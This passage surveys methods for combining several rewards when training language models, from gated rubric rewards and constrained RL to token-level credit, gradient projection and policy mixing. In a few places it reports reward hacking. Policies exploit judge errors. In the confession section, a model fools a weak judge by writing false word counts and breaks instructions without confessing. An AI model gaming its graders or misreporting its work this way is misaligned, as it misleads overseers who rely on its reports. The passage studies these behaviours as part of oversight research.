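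*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates the effect of combining criteria differently. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria in a medical checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if the answer meets all of them, so meeting one criterion is worth little unless the answer is likely to meet the rest of the group. For example, if an answer has an independent 30% chance of meeting each of the other three criteria in a group of four, meeting the fourth earns the group's weight only 2.7% of the time.

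A language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a "failure clause", which voids the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria not used in training, and coverage is the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
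|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

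Grouping the original criteria, without rewriting them, raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the loss. But partial credit and a single overall score both did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. These results are good evidence against scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores, but weaker evidence that strict gates are the best replacement.

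The adjusted weights were also too mild to show that weighting can't solve the problem. The adjustment tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total, and removed or penalised some of the others. If all the criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would still carry about 38% of the positive weight, so an answer could miss all of them and earn most of the reward.

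In science, where the criteria require real derivations, only regrouping the criteria or only rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11.2-point loss. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5 points.

Grouping differs from ranking because it makes every criterion in a group essential. In the chest pain rubric, putting the ambulance advice in a group with the list of other causes would reduce answer A's reward to zero. Answer B would still earn 0.41 from the three criteria outside the group. A high score in one group can also still make up for a low score in another. This may be why ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, and why its appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's.

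### Thresholds with adjustable penalties

A gate applies to each answer separately. Constrained training instead sets a limit on how often, or by how much, the policy may violate a requirement on average, and maximises another objective within that limit. With one requirement, the training objective is

L = E[r] − λ (E[c] − d)

where E[r] is the average reward, E[c] is the average cost of violations, d is the limit, and λ is a penalty that changes during training. If the cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises λ. If the cost falls below the limit, it lowers λ, and the main reward has more influence. The developer chooses a limit, such as violations in 1% of answers, and does not have to guess which weight would achieve it.

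Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), they collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a reward model on the former and a cost model on the latter, and maximised helpfulness while limiting average harm. The paper also points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to respect the limit, and proposes a method that does. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to training on preference pairs. There, a looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless, so the limit adjusts the trade-off between the two objectives but doesn't remove it.

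Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use an adjustable penalty to control length. With a budget of B tokens, an answer of length L receives

r − λ × max((L − B)/B, 0)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch, λ rises if the average length exceeds B and falls if it does not. The budget is an average, so the policy can still write more on hard problems.

Without a ceiling on λ, the penalty could reverse the priorities. If B is 2,000 and λ reaches 3, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns −0.5, less than the 0 that a short wrong answer earns. The method therefore caps λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum length in training. If L_max is 4,000, the cap is 1, and the same correct answer earns at least 0.5.

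With a 2,000-token budget, LACONIC reduced the average response length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests barely changed, from 51.1% to 50.3%. As in the GDPO experiments, the length limit reduced accuracy most on the hardest test, in this case AIME, where it fell from 38.8% to 34.8%. Accuracy on Minerva, another of the four tests, rose by about four points.

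*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with combining adjustable penalties with GRPO. If the algorithm adds the reward and penalties before normalising, the standard deviation it divides by depends on λ, so changing one penalty also changes how much each group counts in the update. Girgis and colleagues normalise each component separately, as GDPO does, and then apply the penalties. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each spending budget its own λ and instead omits the division, because dividing would change the objective.

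Girgis and colleagues tested their method on school mathematics problems. They rewarded short answers and used constraints to keep correctness and valid formatting high.

| Model | Correct, GDPO | Correct, constrained | Tokens, GDPO | Tokens, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% | 71.2% | 297 | 293 |
| 3B | 77.0% | 80.2% | 330 | 350 |
| 7B | 76.8% | 88.7% | 127 | 257 |

The 1.5B result is the most informative because accuracy rose by 8.3 points with almost no change in length. At 7B, GDPO shortened the answers much further and reduced correctness, which is the kind of interference the constraint should prevent. The comparison does not include GDPO with a conditioned length reward, so it does not show whether constraints work better than gates for this task.

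### What gates cost

A gate can leave the policy with little to learn from. If 5% of its answers meet the essential criterion, there is a 66% chance that none in a set of eight will. Every reward and advantage in that set is then zero. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of ProRubric's groups into one, about two-thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

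Girgis and colleagues compared a gate with constraints on a driving benchmark. The benchmark's score acts as the gate. It is zero if the planned route breaks any of four rules, such as causing a collision, and otherwise depends on factors such as progress and comfort. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model in three ways, using this score, a weighted sum of its parts, or constraints with a 99% compliance target. The table shows results for GRPO. The weighted-sum and constraint methods normalise each part separately.

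| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision, real scenes | Progress, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.836 |
| Gated reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.932 | 0.890 |
| Constraints | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.796 |

Training on the benchmark's own score made the model worse on that score. Girgis and colleagues explain that the learning signal collapses when a route breaks any rule. The model learned nothing from scenes where every sampled route broke a rule, and in scenes where every route complied, routes that made more progress earned higher rewards. That may be why progress increased while collisions became more common. The same pattern appeared with Proximal Policy Optimization, where the model trained with the gated reward scored 0.589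 on real scenes and the one trained with constraints scored 0.737.

A gate also magnifies the effect of mistakes in judging the essential criterion. In the chest pain example, suppose the judge wrongly marks answer B as mentioning an ambulance. Its reward rises from 0.55 to 1.0 under the sum, but from 0 to 1.0 under the gate. Each added gate also raises the chance of wrongly failing an answer that meets every essential criterion. If a judge recognises each met criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, an answer that meets five essential criteria passes all five checks only 77% of the time.

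The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was 95.0% accurate on ordinary answers. But it gave undeserved credit in 11.5% of its checks on answers that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and in 18.0% of its checks on answers designed to fool it. Checking extracted values with fixed rules had already lowered these rates from 15.1% and 21.2%. A policy that finds such an error can exploit it repeatedly, and the gate then also releases the reward for every other criterion.

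If the policy never meets the essential criterion, the gated reward is always zero, so generating more answers does not help. An adjustable penalty has the same weakness if it records only whether each answer fails the criterion. When every answer fails, they all receive the same penalty, and normalisation removes it however large λ becomes. Partial credit for coming close to the criterion can restore a signal. Otherwise, the developer has to train the model to meet the criterion at least occasionally, for example with supervised fine-tuning, before the gate can help.

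## Crediting each criterion to the part of the answer it concerns

Gates and constraints change how much each criterion counts, but GRPO still applies the resulting advantage to every token of an answer. Suppose four answers to 17 × 6 all reach 102 by correct arithmetic, but the fourth doesn't put its result in a box. If the correct number and the box each earn one point, the boxed answers get advantages of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. The update makes the fourth answer's correct arithmetic less likely, as well as its unboxed last line. *R³L* (2026) describes the same problem in longer tasks, where a failure at the last step suppresses the correct reasoning before it.

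The update can also reinforce a fault. If the other three answers had been wrong and unboxed, the unboxed 102 would have had an advantage of +1.73, and the update would have made leaving out the box more likely.

Much of this error cancels out. If the four answers in the first group are equally long and contain the same arithmetic, those tokens get +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, for a total of zero. If the fourth answer words its arithmetic differently, training discourages that wording for no good reason, but this should average out over many samples. A single advantage for the whole answer therefore mainly makes learning slower and noisier. More precise credit should speed up learning if it reaches the right tokens.

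The idea goes back to fine-grained RLHF, which in 2023 scored separate segments of an answer for separate kinds of error.

### A credit for every criterion and token

CoCA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, fills in a matrix with a row for each criterion and a column for each token. It first sets the average of each row:

A_ij = s_j (z_ij − z̄_j) / Σ s

Here s_j is the points for criterion j, z_ij is 1 if answer i meets it and 0 if not, and z̄_j is the share of the group that meets it. The sum covers the criteria with positive points. In the original box example, where half the group had the right number and half had a box, the unboxed 102 gets +0.25 for accuracy and −0.25 for format.

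CoCA then estimates which tokens each criterion concerns. It runs the policy over the finished answer twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the criterion added as an instruction. At each token, it measures how much the instruction changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The measure, d_t, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically and has a fixed upper limit. The weight of token t is

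ω_t = T × exp(β d_t) / Σ_u exp(β d_u)

where T is the number of tokens and β controls how sharply the credit concentrates. The weights average 1, so they move a criterion's credit around without changing its total or its sign.

Finally, CoCA multiplies each row's credit by its weights and adds up the columns. Suppose the unboxed answer has eight tokens of arithmetic and two in its last line, β is 5, and d_t is 0.4 for relevant tokens and 0 for the rest.

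| | Each arithmetic token | Each last-line token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy credit | +0.30 | +0.04 |
| Format credit | −0.11 | −0.81 |
| Advantage | +0.19 | −0.77 |

This answer gave ordinary GRPO no training signal. CoCA reinforces the arithmetic and discourages the last line, although the ten advantages still add up to zero. To limit overhead, it targets specific parts of each answer only for the two criteria with the largest credits, and spreads the credit for the other criteria evenly across the answer.

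Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on medical and scientific questions and averaged the results over seven tests. Their seven baselines included the ordinary rubric reward and HeRL, the strongest of them, which shows the model the criteria it failed. The table also includes variants of CoCA with different token weights.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 60.3 |
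| HeRL | 61.4 |
| CoCA | 64.5 |
| CoCA, same token weights for every criterion | 61.7 |
| CoCA, shuffled token weights | 53.1 |

Concentrating the whole advantage on certain tokens, with the same weights for every criterion, accounts for 1.4 points of the 4.2-point gain over the ordinary reward. The other 2.8 points come from giving each criterion its own weights, which requires a decomposed reward. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain these gains, because the average score had a standard deviation of at most 0.24 over three runs. The gain was 4.1 points on Qwen3-4B but only 1.3 on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

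The extra computation lengthened each training step by 3.8%, from 336 to 349 seconds. In medicine, training with the ordinary reward took 35 hours to reach its best validation score, which CoCA passed after 12 hours. This fits the expectation of faster learning, though CoCA's final score was also higher.

Better averages could still hide losses on particular criteria, so Zhu and colleagues compared the trained models with the starting model criterion by criterion.

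| Change during training | Medicine, ordinary | Medicine, CoCA | Science, ordinary | Science, CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet criteria that became met | 36.7% | 46.3% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Met criteria that became unmet | 10.8% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.6% |

The losses in the second row bear directly on interference, and CoCA reduced them by about a fifth in both subjects. But an unchanged model would also meet somewhat different criteria if it answered the same question twice, and the figures don't separate these chance losses from losses caused by training. The criteria also come from the same kind of rubric as the training data, so the result can't be extended to unrelated skills.

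Zhu and colleagues also report that in about half of the sampled answers, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the overall advantage. With seven or eight criteria per question, at least one can easily differ from the overall result. The finding shows that answers often have both strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how much harm uniform credit does.

### Subtasks and steps in long tasks

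An agent's attempt at a task can run to dozens of turns, so a single advantage may cover many unrelated decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attempts at a science experiment that both score 0.4. One fails to collect all the materials, while the other collects them but misreads the results.

Their method, RLDS, uses a fixed list of subtasks for each type of task. The policy grades its own attempt from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the turn that decided the outcome. RLDS then divides the attempt's reward R in proportion to the grades:

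r_k = R × (g_k − 1) / Σ_j (g_j − 1)

If the second attempt gets a 4 for collecting and a 2 for interpreting, its shares are 0.3 and 0.1. If the first attempt gets a 2 for collecting and a 4 for interpreting, the group average is 0.2 for each subtask, so the second attempt's advantages are +0.1 for collecting and −0.1 for interpreting. RLDS multiplies each advantage by a fixed importance weight, uses a bell curve to concentrate it around the deciding turn, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the batch.

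Because the shares must add up to the reward, the policy cannot inflate its reward by grading itself generously. But this rule distorts the comparison between attempts. Suppose one attempt earns 1.0 and gets a 5 on both subtasks, while another earns 0.6, with a 5 for collecting and a 1 for interpreting. Their shares for collecting are 0.5 and 0.6, so the first attempt gets a negative advantage for collecting even though it did that subtask perfectly. An attempt that earns nothing has no reward to divide, so it gets no credit for the subtasks it did well.

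Terzolo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks and compared RLDS with ordinary GRPO.

| Task | Gain over GRPO | Time per step, GRPO | Time per step, RLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (experiments in a text-based world) | 11.5 points | 294 s | 262 s |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 9.8 points | 50 s | 119 s |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | within noise | 70 s | 157 s |
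| DeepResearch (research with four tools) | within noise | 163 s | 268 s |

RLDS also has the model reflect on failed attempts and retry them from partway through, which saved time on the long ScienceWorld tasks. It then trains the model to imitate successful retries. The stated gains are over plain GRPO, so they include any contribution from the retries and imitation. A second baseline used the same reflections and retries with ordinary advantages, but the stated gains are not measured against it. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs.

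The gains were larger on tasks where the subtask advantages within an attempt more often had different signs, as expected from the argument for splitting. But there were only four tasks, and they also differed in length and reward, so the cause isn't established. Task scores improved, but the results don't show whether improving one subtask made another worse.

*DRACO* more clearly isolates the effect of crediting individual steps. In that paper, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. A judge checks each criterion once per attempt and cites the steps responsible for its verdict. A step's quality Q is the pass rate among the criteria for which it was cited. Uncited steps get the average quality.

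If the attempt's advantage A is positive, a step's weight w is Q, and if A is negative, w is 1 − Q. Each token in the step then gets

a = A × N w / (n Σ w)

where n is the number of tokens in the step, N is the number in all steps, and the sum covers all steps. Suppose an attempt with an advantage of −1 has three equally long steps with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are 0, −1 and −2. The good step escapes punishment but earns no reward, because DRACO never gives a step the opposite sign to its attempt. CoCA can give a token the opposite sign to its answer, because it adds up the positive and negative credits of different criteria at each token.

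The next table shows the percentage of tasks the models solved. The "new rubrics" runs used criteria written for each task during training, based on the model's current attempts. The third column counts only tasks that the model solved in all three attempts. Training did not include τ-bench, a customer-service test.

| Training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | Challenge, all three attempts | τ-bench |
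|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 31.7 | 15.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 45.6 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 41.9 | 18.7 |
| New rubrics | 82.1 | 59.3 | 42.5 | 19.7 |
| New rubrics, step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 | 43.9 | 20.4 |

Step credit improved all four measures with the new rubrics but worsened three of them with the fixed rubric. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that general criteria give the judge little basis for singling out steps. They did not measure variation between training runs, and most of the differences are small. The full method also beat a model trained on AppWorld's own success tests, which reached 80.0% on the normal tasks. These scores don't show whether step credit reduced conflict between criteria.

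DRACO's main expense is the judge, which cost $1,607 for 100 training steps. Using the policy as its own judge cut this to $316 but lowered the result on the normal tasks from 85.3% to 81.1%.

### When credit reaches the wrong tokens

To assign token credit, a person or model must decide which tokens each criterion concerns. The shuffled variant of CoCA kept the same credits but moved them to random positions, and the trained model scored 53.1, lower than before training. Random misplacements should cancel out over many answers, so the added noise was probably enough to lower the score. Systematic misplacement, such as always crediting an answer's opening sentence, would not cancel out.

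To check where CoCA assigns credit, Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of answers and criteria and had GPT-6 Astra mark the words in each answer that were relevant to the criterion. They reviewed a fifth of the markings by hand. The average d_t was higher on marked words than on unmarked words in 98.8% of pairs, but it was at least twice as high in only 47.0% of the medical pairs and 61.6% of the scientific ones.

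A small change to the cue substantially lowered CoCA's average, to 54.2. In that version, the weights depended on whether the instruction made the chosen token more or less likely, instead of on how much it changed the whole distribution. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) multiplies a similar signed change by a coefficient and adds it to each token's advantage. The drop in CoCA's score is a reason for caution about that method but does not test it, because CoCA uses the cue to divide up credit that the judge's verdicts have already determined.

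*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) instead trains a separate model to find the relevant tokens, using passages that a language model has labelled. Some of its training examples are good answers that a language model has rewritten to break one constraint with as few changes as possible. The method normalises each criterion's credit over the tokens of a single answer, so meeting one criterion gives negative credit to text unrelated to it. For example, if two of ten tokens are fully relevant to a criterion the answer meets and the rest are irrelevant, the two get +2 and the other eight get −0.5. The method averages these values over all criteria and adds them, at half weight, to the ordinary advantage, which may hide the effect.

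*R³L* avoids part of the problem by comparing a failed attempt with a retry that starts partway through. The turns before that point are identical in both, so they can't explain the difference, and the method leaves them out of the update. It still gives the same credit to everything after that point.

Some criteria have no obvious location in the answer. Brevity and tone depend on the whole answer, and a missing warning has no tokens. CoCA would probably penalize the text where the warning could have gone, though that text may be good. In RLDS and DRACO, the grader has to name a turn or step even for these criteria. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better scores do not prove that a method credited the right steps, since it can improve a model while crediting the wrong ones.

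### A separate output with its own reward

Attribution is simple when each objective has its own output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed and reports whether the answer followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the main answer's reward. In a matrix like CoCA's, the honesty row would be zero for every token of the main answer.

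A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn a second one for admitting that it cheated. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the second reward, because a judge can verify an admission more easily than find a hidden fault. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

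In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The task required sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The separate reward for confessions didn't stop this cheating, and the main answers got worse. It did keep the confessions honest, and they became more accurate.

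It is less clear whether confession training affects performance on the main task. OpenAI compared the model with a control trained without confessions, but neither its announcement nor the later post by Barak and colleagues gives main-task scores for the two models. Separate rewards do not rule out an effect, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confession.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) provides some evidence that training for one objective can interfere with another. One experiment trained a model to avoid certain ingredients. Supervised fine-tuning raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but the model's score for reporting the rule fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Reinforcement learning reached the same compliance and lowered the reporting score to 0.07. Another reward was meant to teach the model to apply the rule to itself but not to others. When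 the reward for one case rose, the reward for the other fell, and the model ended up including the ingredients in both cases.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the honest reports. The adapter is inactive while the model writes its main answer, so training the reports cannot change that answer.

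## Separate gradients and separately trained policies

The adapter in *Split Personality Training* separates two objectives by giving each its own output and weights. Objectives that concern the same answer usually have to share an output and weights, but a method can still keep their gradients separate or train a separate policy for each reward.

### How projection removes a conflict

A real gradient has an entry for every weight, but two weights are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the helpfulness gradient on the current batch is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Raising the first weight makes answers more helpful but less safe, and raising the second makes them safer.

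For a very small step, the change in an objective is proportional to the dot product of its gradient with the step. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4, so they conflict. A small step along their sum, (3, 1), changes helpfulness in proportion to 4 × 3 = 12 and safety in proportion to −3 + 1 = −2. Safety gets worse because its gradient is shorter.

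Tianhe Yu and colleagues developed PCGrad in 2020 for models that learn several tasks at once. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g̃_1 = g_1 − (g_1·g_2 / |g_2|²) g_2

with the same formula for g_2. The helpfulness gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the safety gradient becomes (−1, 1) + 0.25 × (4, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum, (2, 3), raises helpfulness by 8 and safety by 1. If the gradients do not conflict, PCGrad simply adds them.

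A method that gives safety priority projects only the helpfulness gradient, and the resulting update, (1, 3), improves both objectives. If helpfulness has priority, the update is (4, 1), which lowers safety by 3. This kind of projection therefore protects only the objective with priority.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, instead looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

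minimise |α g_1 + (1 − α) g_2|², with α between 0 and 1

Here α is 3/13, and the update improves both objectives by 8/13. The gains are equal because the shortest average is perpendicular to the difference between the gradients. If the shortest average has length zero, no small step improves every objective.

These updates have different lengths, so the table shows the changes for steps of equal length.

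| Update | Direction | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +3.79 | −0.63 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | +2.22 | +0.28 |
| Projection, safety first | (1, 3) | +1.26 | +0.63 |
| Projection, helpfulness first | (4, 1) | +3.88 | −0.73 |
| MGDA | (1, 5) | +0.78 | +0.78 |

Every row is a weighted sum of the original gradients. PCGrad's (2, 3), for example, is 1.25 times the helpfulness gradient plus 3 times the safety gradient. An ordinary sum would also have improved both objectives if the developer had given safety between two and four times the weight of helpfulness. Unlike an ordinary sum, the gradient methods set new weights for every batch.

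### Rescaled gradients in GAPO

Because MGDA gives every objective the same gain, it makes little progress on the others when one is nearly as good as it can get. If the safety gradient in the example shrank to a tenth of its length, MGDA's gain in helpfulness would fall from 0.62 to about 0.01.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing each gradient by its length, or by its length squared, before finding the shortest weighted average. The method, GAPO, then gives larger gains to objectives with longer gradients. With two objectives, the first version simply averages the rescaled gradients, because the shortest weighted average of two gradients of equal length is their midpoint. The second version gives the same direction as PCGrad when the two gradients conflict.

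Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with Proximal Policy Optimization, using existing models to score helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows scores on two sets of test prompts, PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU) and HH-RLHF (HH). Safe RLHF is the constrained method described earlier, and Fast RL adjusts the weights on the rewards during training.

| Training | PKU helpful | PKU harmless | HH helpful | HH harmless |
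|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, divided by length squared | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

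Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on every measure. But the scores come from the same two models that supplied the training rewards, so some of the gain could come from answers that exploit those models' mistakes. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the version that divides each gradient by its length did much better than the one that divides by length squared, although their reward-model scores on HH-RLHF had differed little.

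Storing a full gradient for each objective multiplies gradient memory by the number of objectives. GAPO avoids this by using only the gradients of the model's last layer to choose each objective's weight. However, gradients that agree in the last layer may conflict in earlier ones, so the proof that every objective improves no longer applies to the whole model.

It is also unclear which update the experiments used. The formula in the paper's appendix applies the chosen weights to the original losses, without the rescaling. With two objectives and each gradient divided by its length, that would be an ordinary sum with equal weights. The formula may be an abbreviation of what the code does.

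### Conflict-averse training on preference pairs

Gradient methods do not need a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. If the pairs are labeled separately for each objective, each objective has its own DPO loss and gradient. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that combines these gradients.

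RACO modifies conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from 2021. Their version of CAGrad starts from g_0, the sum of the gradients under the developer's weights w, and adds a correction:

G = g_0 + c |g_0| × G_p / |G_p|, where G_p = p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2

The algorithm sets p_1 and p_2, which sum to 1, to favour whichever objective would otherwise improve least. The constant c, which is below 1, limits the size of the correction.

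This correction can override the developer's priorities. In a small example by Chen and colleagues, an objective with a weight of 5% gets 69% of the correction, which then points partly against g_0 (cosine −0.46). RACO caps each p at the developer's weight, which cuts that objective's p from 0.69 to 0.05 and leaves the other's at 0.31. The cosine rises to 0.98, so in this example the cap removes most of the difference between CAGrad and a weighted sum.

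The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For one objective, the preferred summary was the one people had rated higher, and for the other it was the shorter one. The baselines were AMoPO, another method without reward models, and DPO on a weighted sum of the losses. With 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved the Llama model's quality, but only RACO also improved its conciseness. Across five weightings, RACO gave the best combinations of quality and conciseness with both models.

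The safety results were less consistent. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with each baseline's. RACO won about 43% to 79% of the comparisons. Its win rate fell below 50% only when harmlessness had at least half the weight, which they attribute to the judge's instructions to put harmlessness first. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 83 prompts, in which case chance could move a result by about ten percentage points.

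For two objectives, finding p only requires solving a quadratic equation. The main overhead is computing and storing a gradient for each objective. The paper doesn't compare RACO's memory use or training time with the baselines'.

### Separate clipping in ORPG

ORPG, the method of Fang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning and also applies GRPO's clipping rule to each reward separately. This matters because training updates the policy several times on one batch of answers, so its token probabilities drift from those it had when it generated them.

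ORPG uses clipping, so a positive advantage has no further effect on a token whose probability has risen by more than 28%. Suppose a token's probability has risen by 30%, and two rewards give its answer advantages of +1 and −1. If the method adds the advantages before clipping, they cancel and have no effect on the token. If it clips them separately, the positive advantage has no effect, but the negative one still lowers the token's probability.

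ORPG uses the projections described above when the resulting gradients conflict, and slightly reduces the influence of the longer gradient when they agree. To do this, it computes a second sum after replacing each gradient's length with its square root, moves the original sum up to 25% of the way towards the second, and restores the original length. The move is larger when the two gradients are closer in direction. For gradients of lengths 9 and 1 with a cosine of 0.6, the ratio of their contributions falls from 9 to about 7.1, which turns the update by roughly one degree.

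Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for usefulness and harmlessness, using separate 7-billion-parameter models as scorers. The table shows averages over three sets of test prompts and three training runs. The methods in the last five rows use separate clipping.

| Update | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
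| PCGrad | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| CAGrad | 5.18 | 6.63 |
| ORPG without projection | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The gradients never conflicted in this experiment, so PCGrad performed the same calculation as the plain sum, and the difference between their scores is chance. The training prompts were ordinary instructions, for which a useful answer is usually also harmless, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of projection when helpfulness and safety seriously conflict. In ORPG's own training, conflicts appeared only in the last third, in about 19% of updates. Projecting the conflicting gradients added less than 0.05 to either score.

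Nearly all of ORPG's gain over the plain sum came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. These small changes of direction had a surprisingly large effect. The average usefulness score varied by only 0.0004 between ORPG's three runs, which is very little for separately trained models that sample their answers at random, so this figure probably understates the uncertainty.

ORPG uses the full gradients, one for each reward. For a model with 4 billion parameters, each gradient takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Computing them requires a separate backward pass through the model for each reward. Combining them takes little compute by comparison, because the formulas need only the two gradients' lengths and their dot product. A mathematics run of 100 steps took 21.9 hours on eight H200 processors, about 60% of it spent updating the policy. Fang and colleagues give no times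 for the other methods. They tested ORPG only with two rewards, and they leave open how to combine more than two gradients when some agree and others conflict.

### A policy for each reward

A developer can train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies when generating an answer, instead of reconciling gradients at every training step. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the policies' token probabilities. Suppose one policy gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying the square roots of each word's two probabilities, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives 0.57 and 0.43. Taking square roots gives both policies an exponent of 0.5, and raising one exponent while lowering the other changes the balance between the policies without retraining.

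Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy to imitate answers that fail on any reward, and divides by its probabilities. The combined policy is

π* ∝ (π_1^α_1 × … × π_N^α_N) / π_neg^γ

where the α's minus γ add up to 1.

In theory, this gives the same result as mixing the rewards. If training with a KL penalty reached its ideal solution, the policy for reward k would be proportional to μ exp(η R_k), where μ is the reference policy and η sets how strongly the reward counts. Multiplying these policies together gives

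π* ∝ μ exp(η (Σ α_k R_k − γψ))

where ψ is a penalty for answers that do badly on any reward. This is the ideal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards minus that penalty. Any advantage of PRISM must therefore come from easier training, from the penalty, or from being able to change the weights afterwards.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives percentages, and each of its last three rows shows results with one part of PRISM changed.

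| Training | Correct format | Accuracy as scored in training | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum of rewards | 64.4 | 27.8 | 51.3 |
| GDPO | 93.8 | 36.4 | 52.1 |
| PRISM | 95.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| One positive policy for all rewards | 94.0 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| No negative policy | 94.9 | 34.8 | 52.8 |
| Each policy writes its own training answers | 94.8 | 34.6 | 52.5 |

Using separate positive policies added between one and two points. The method's lead over GDPO was similarly small, and GDPO was slightly ahead on one measure.

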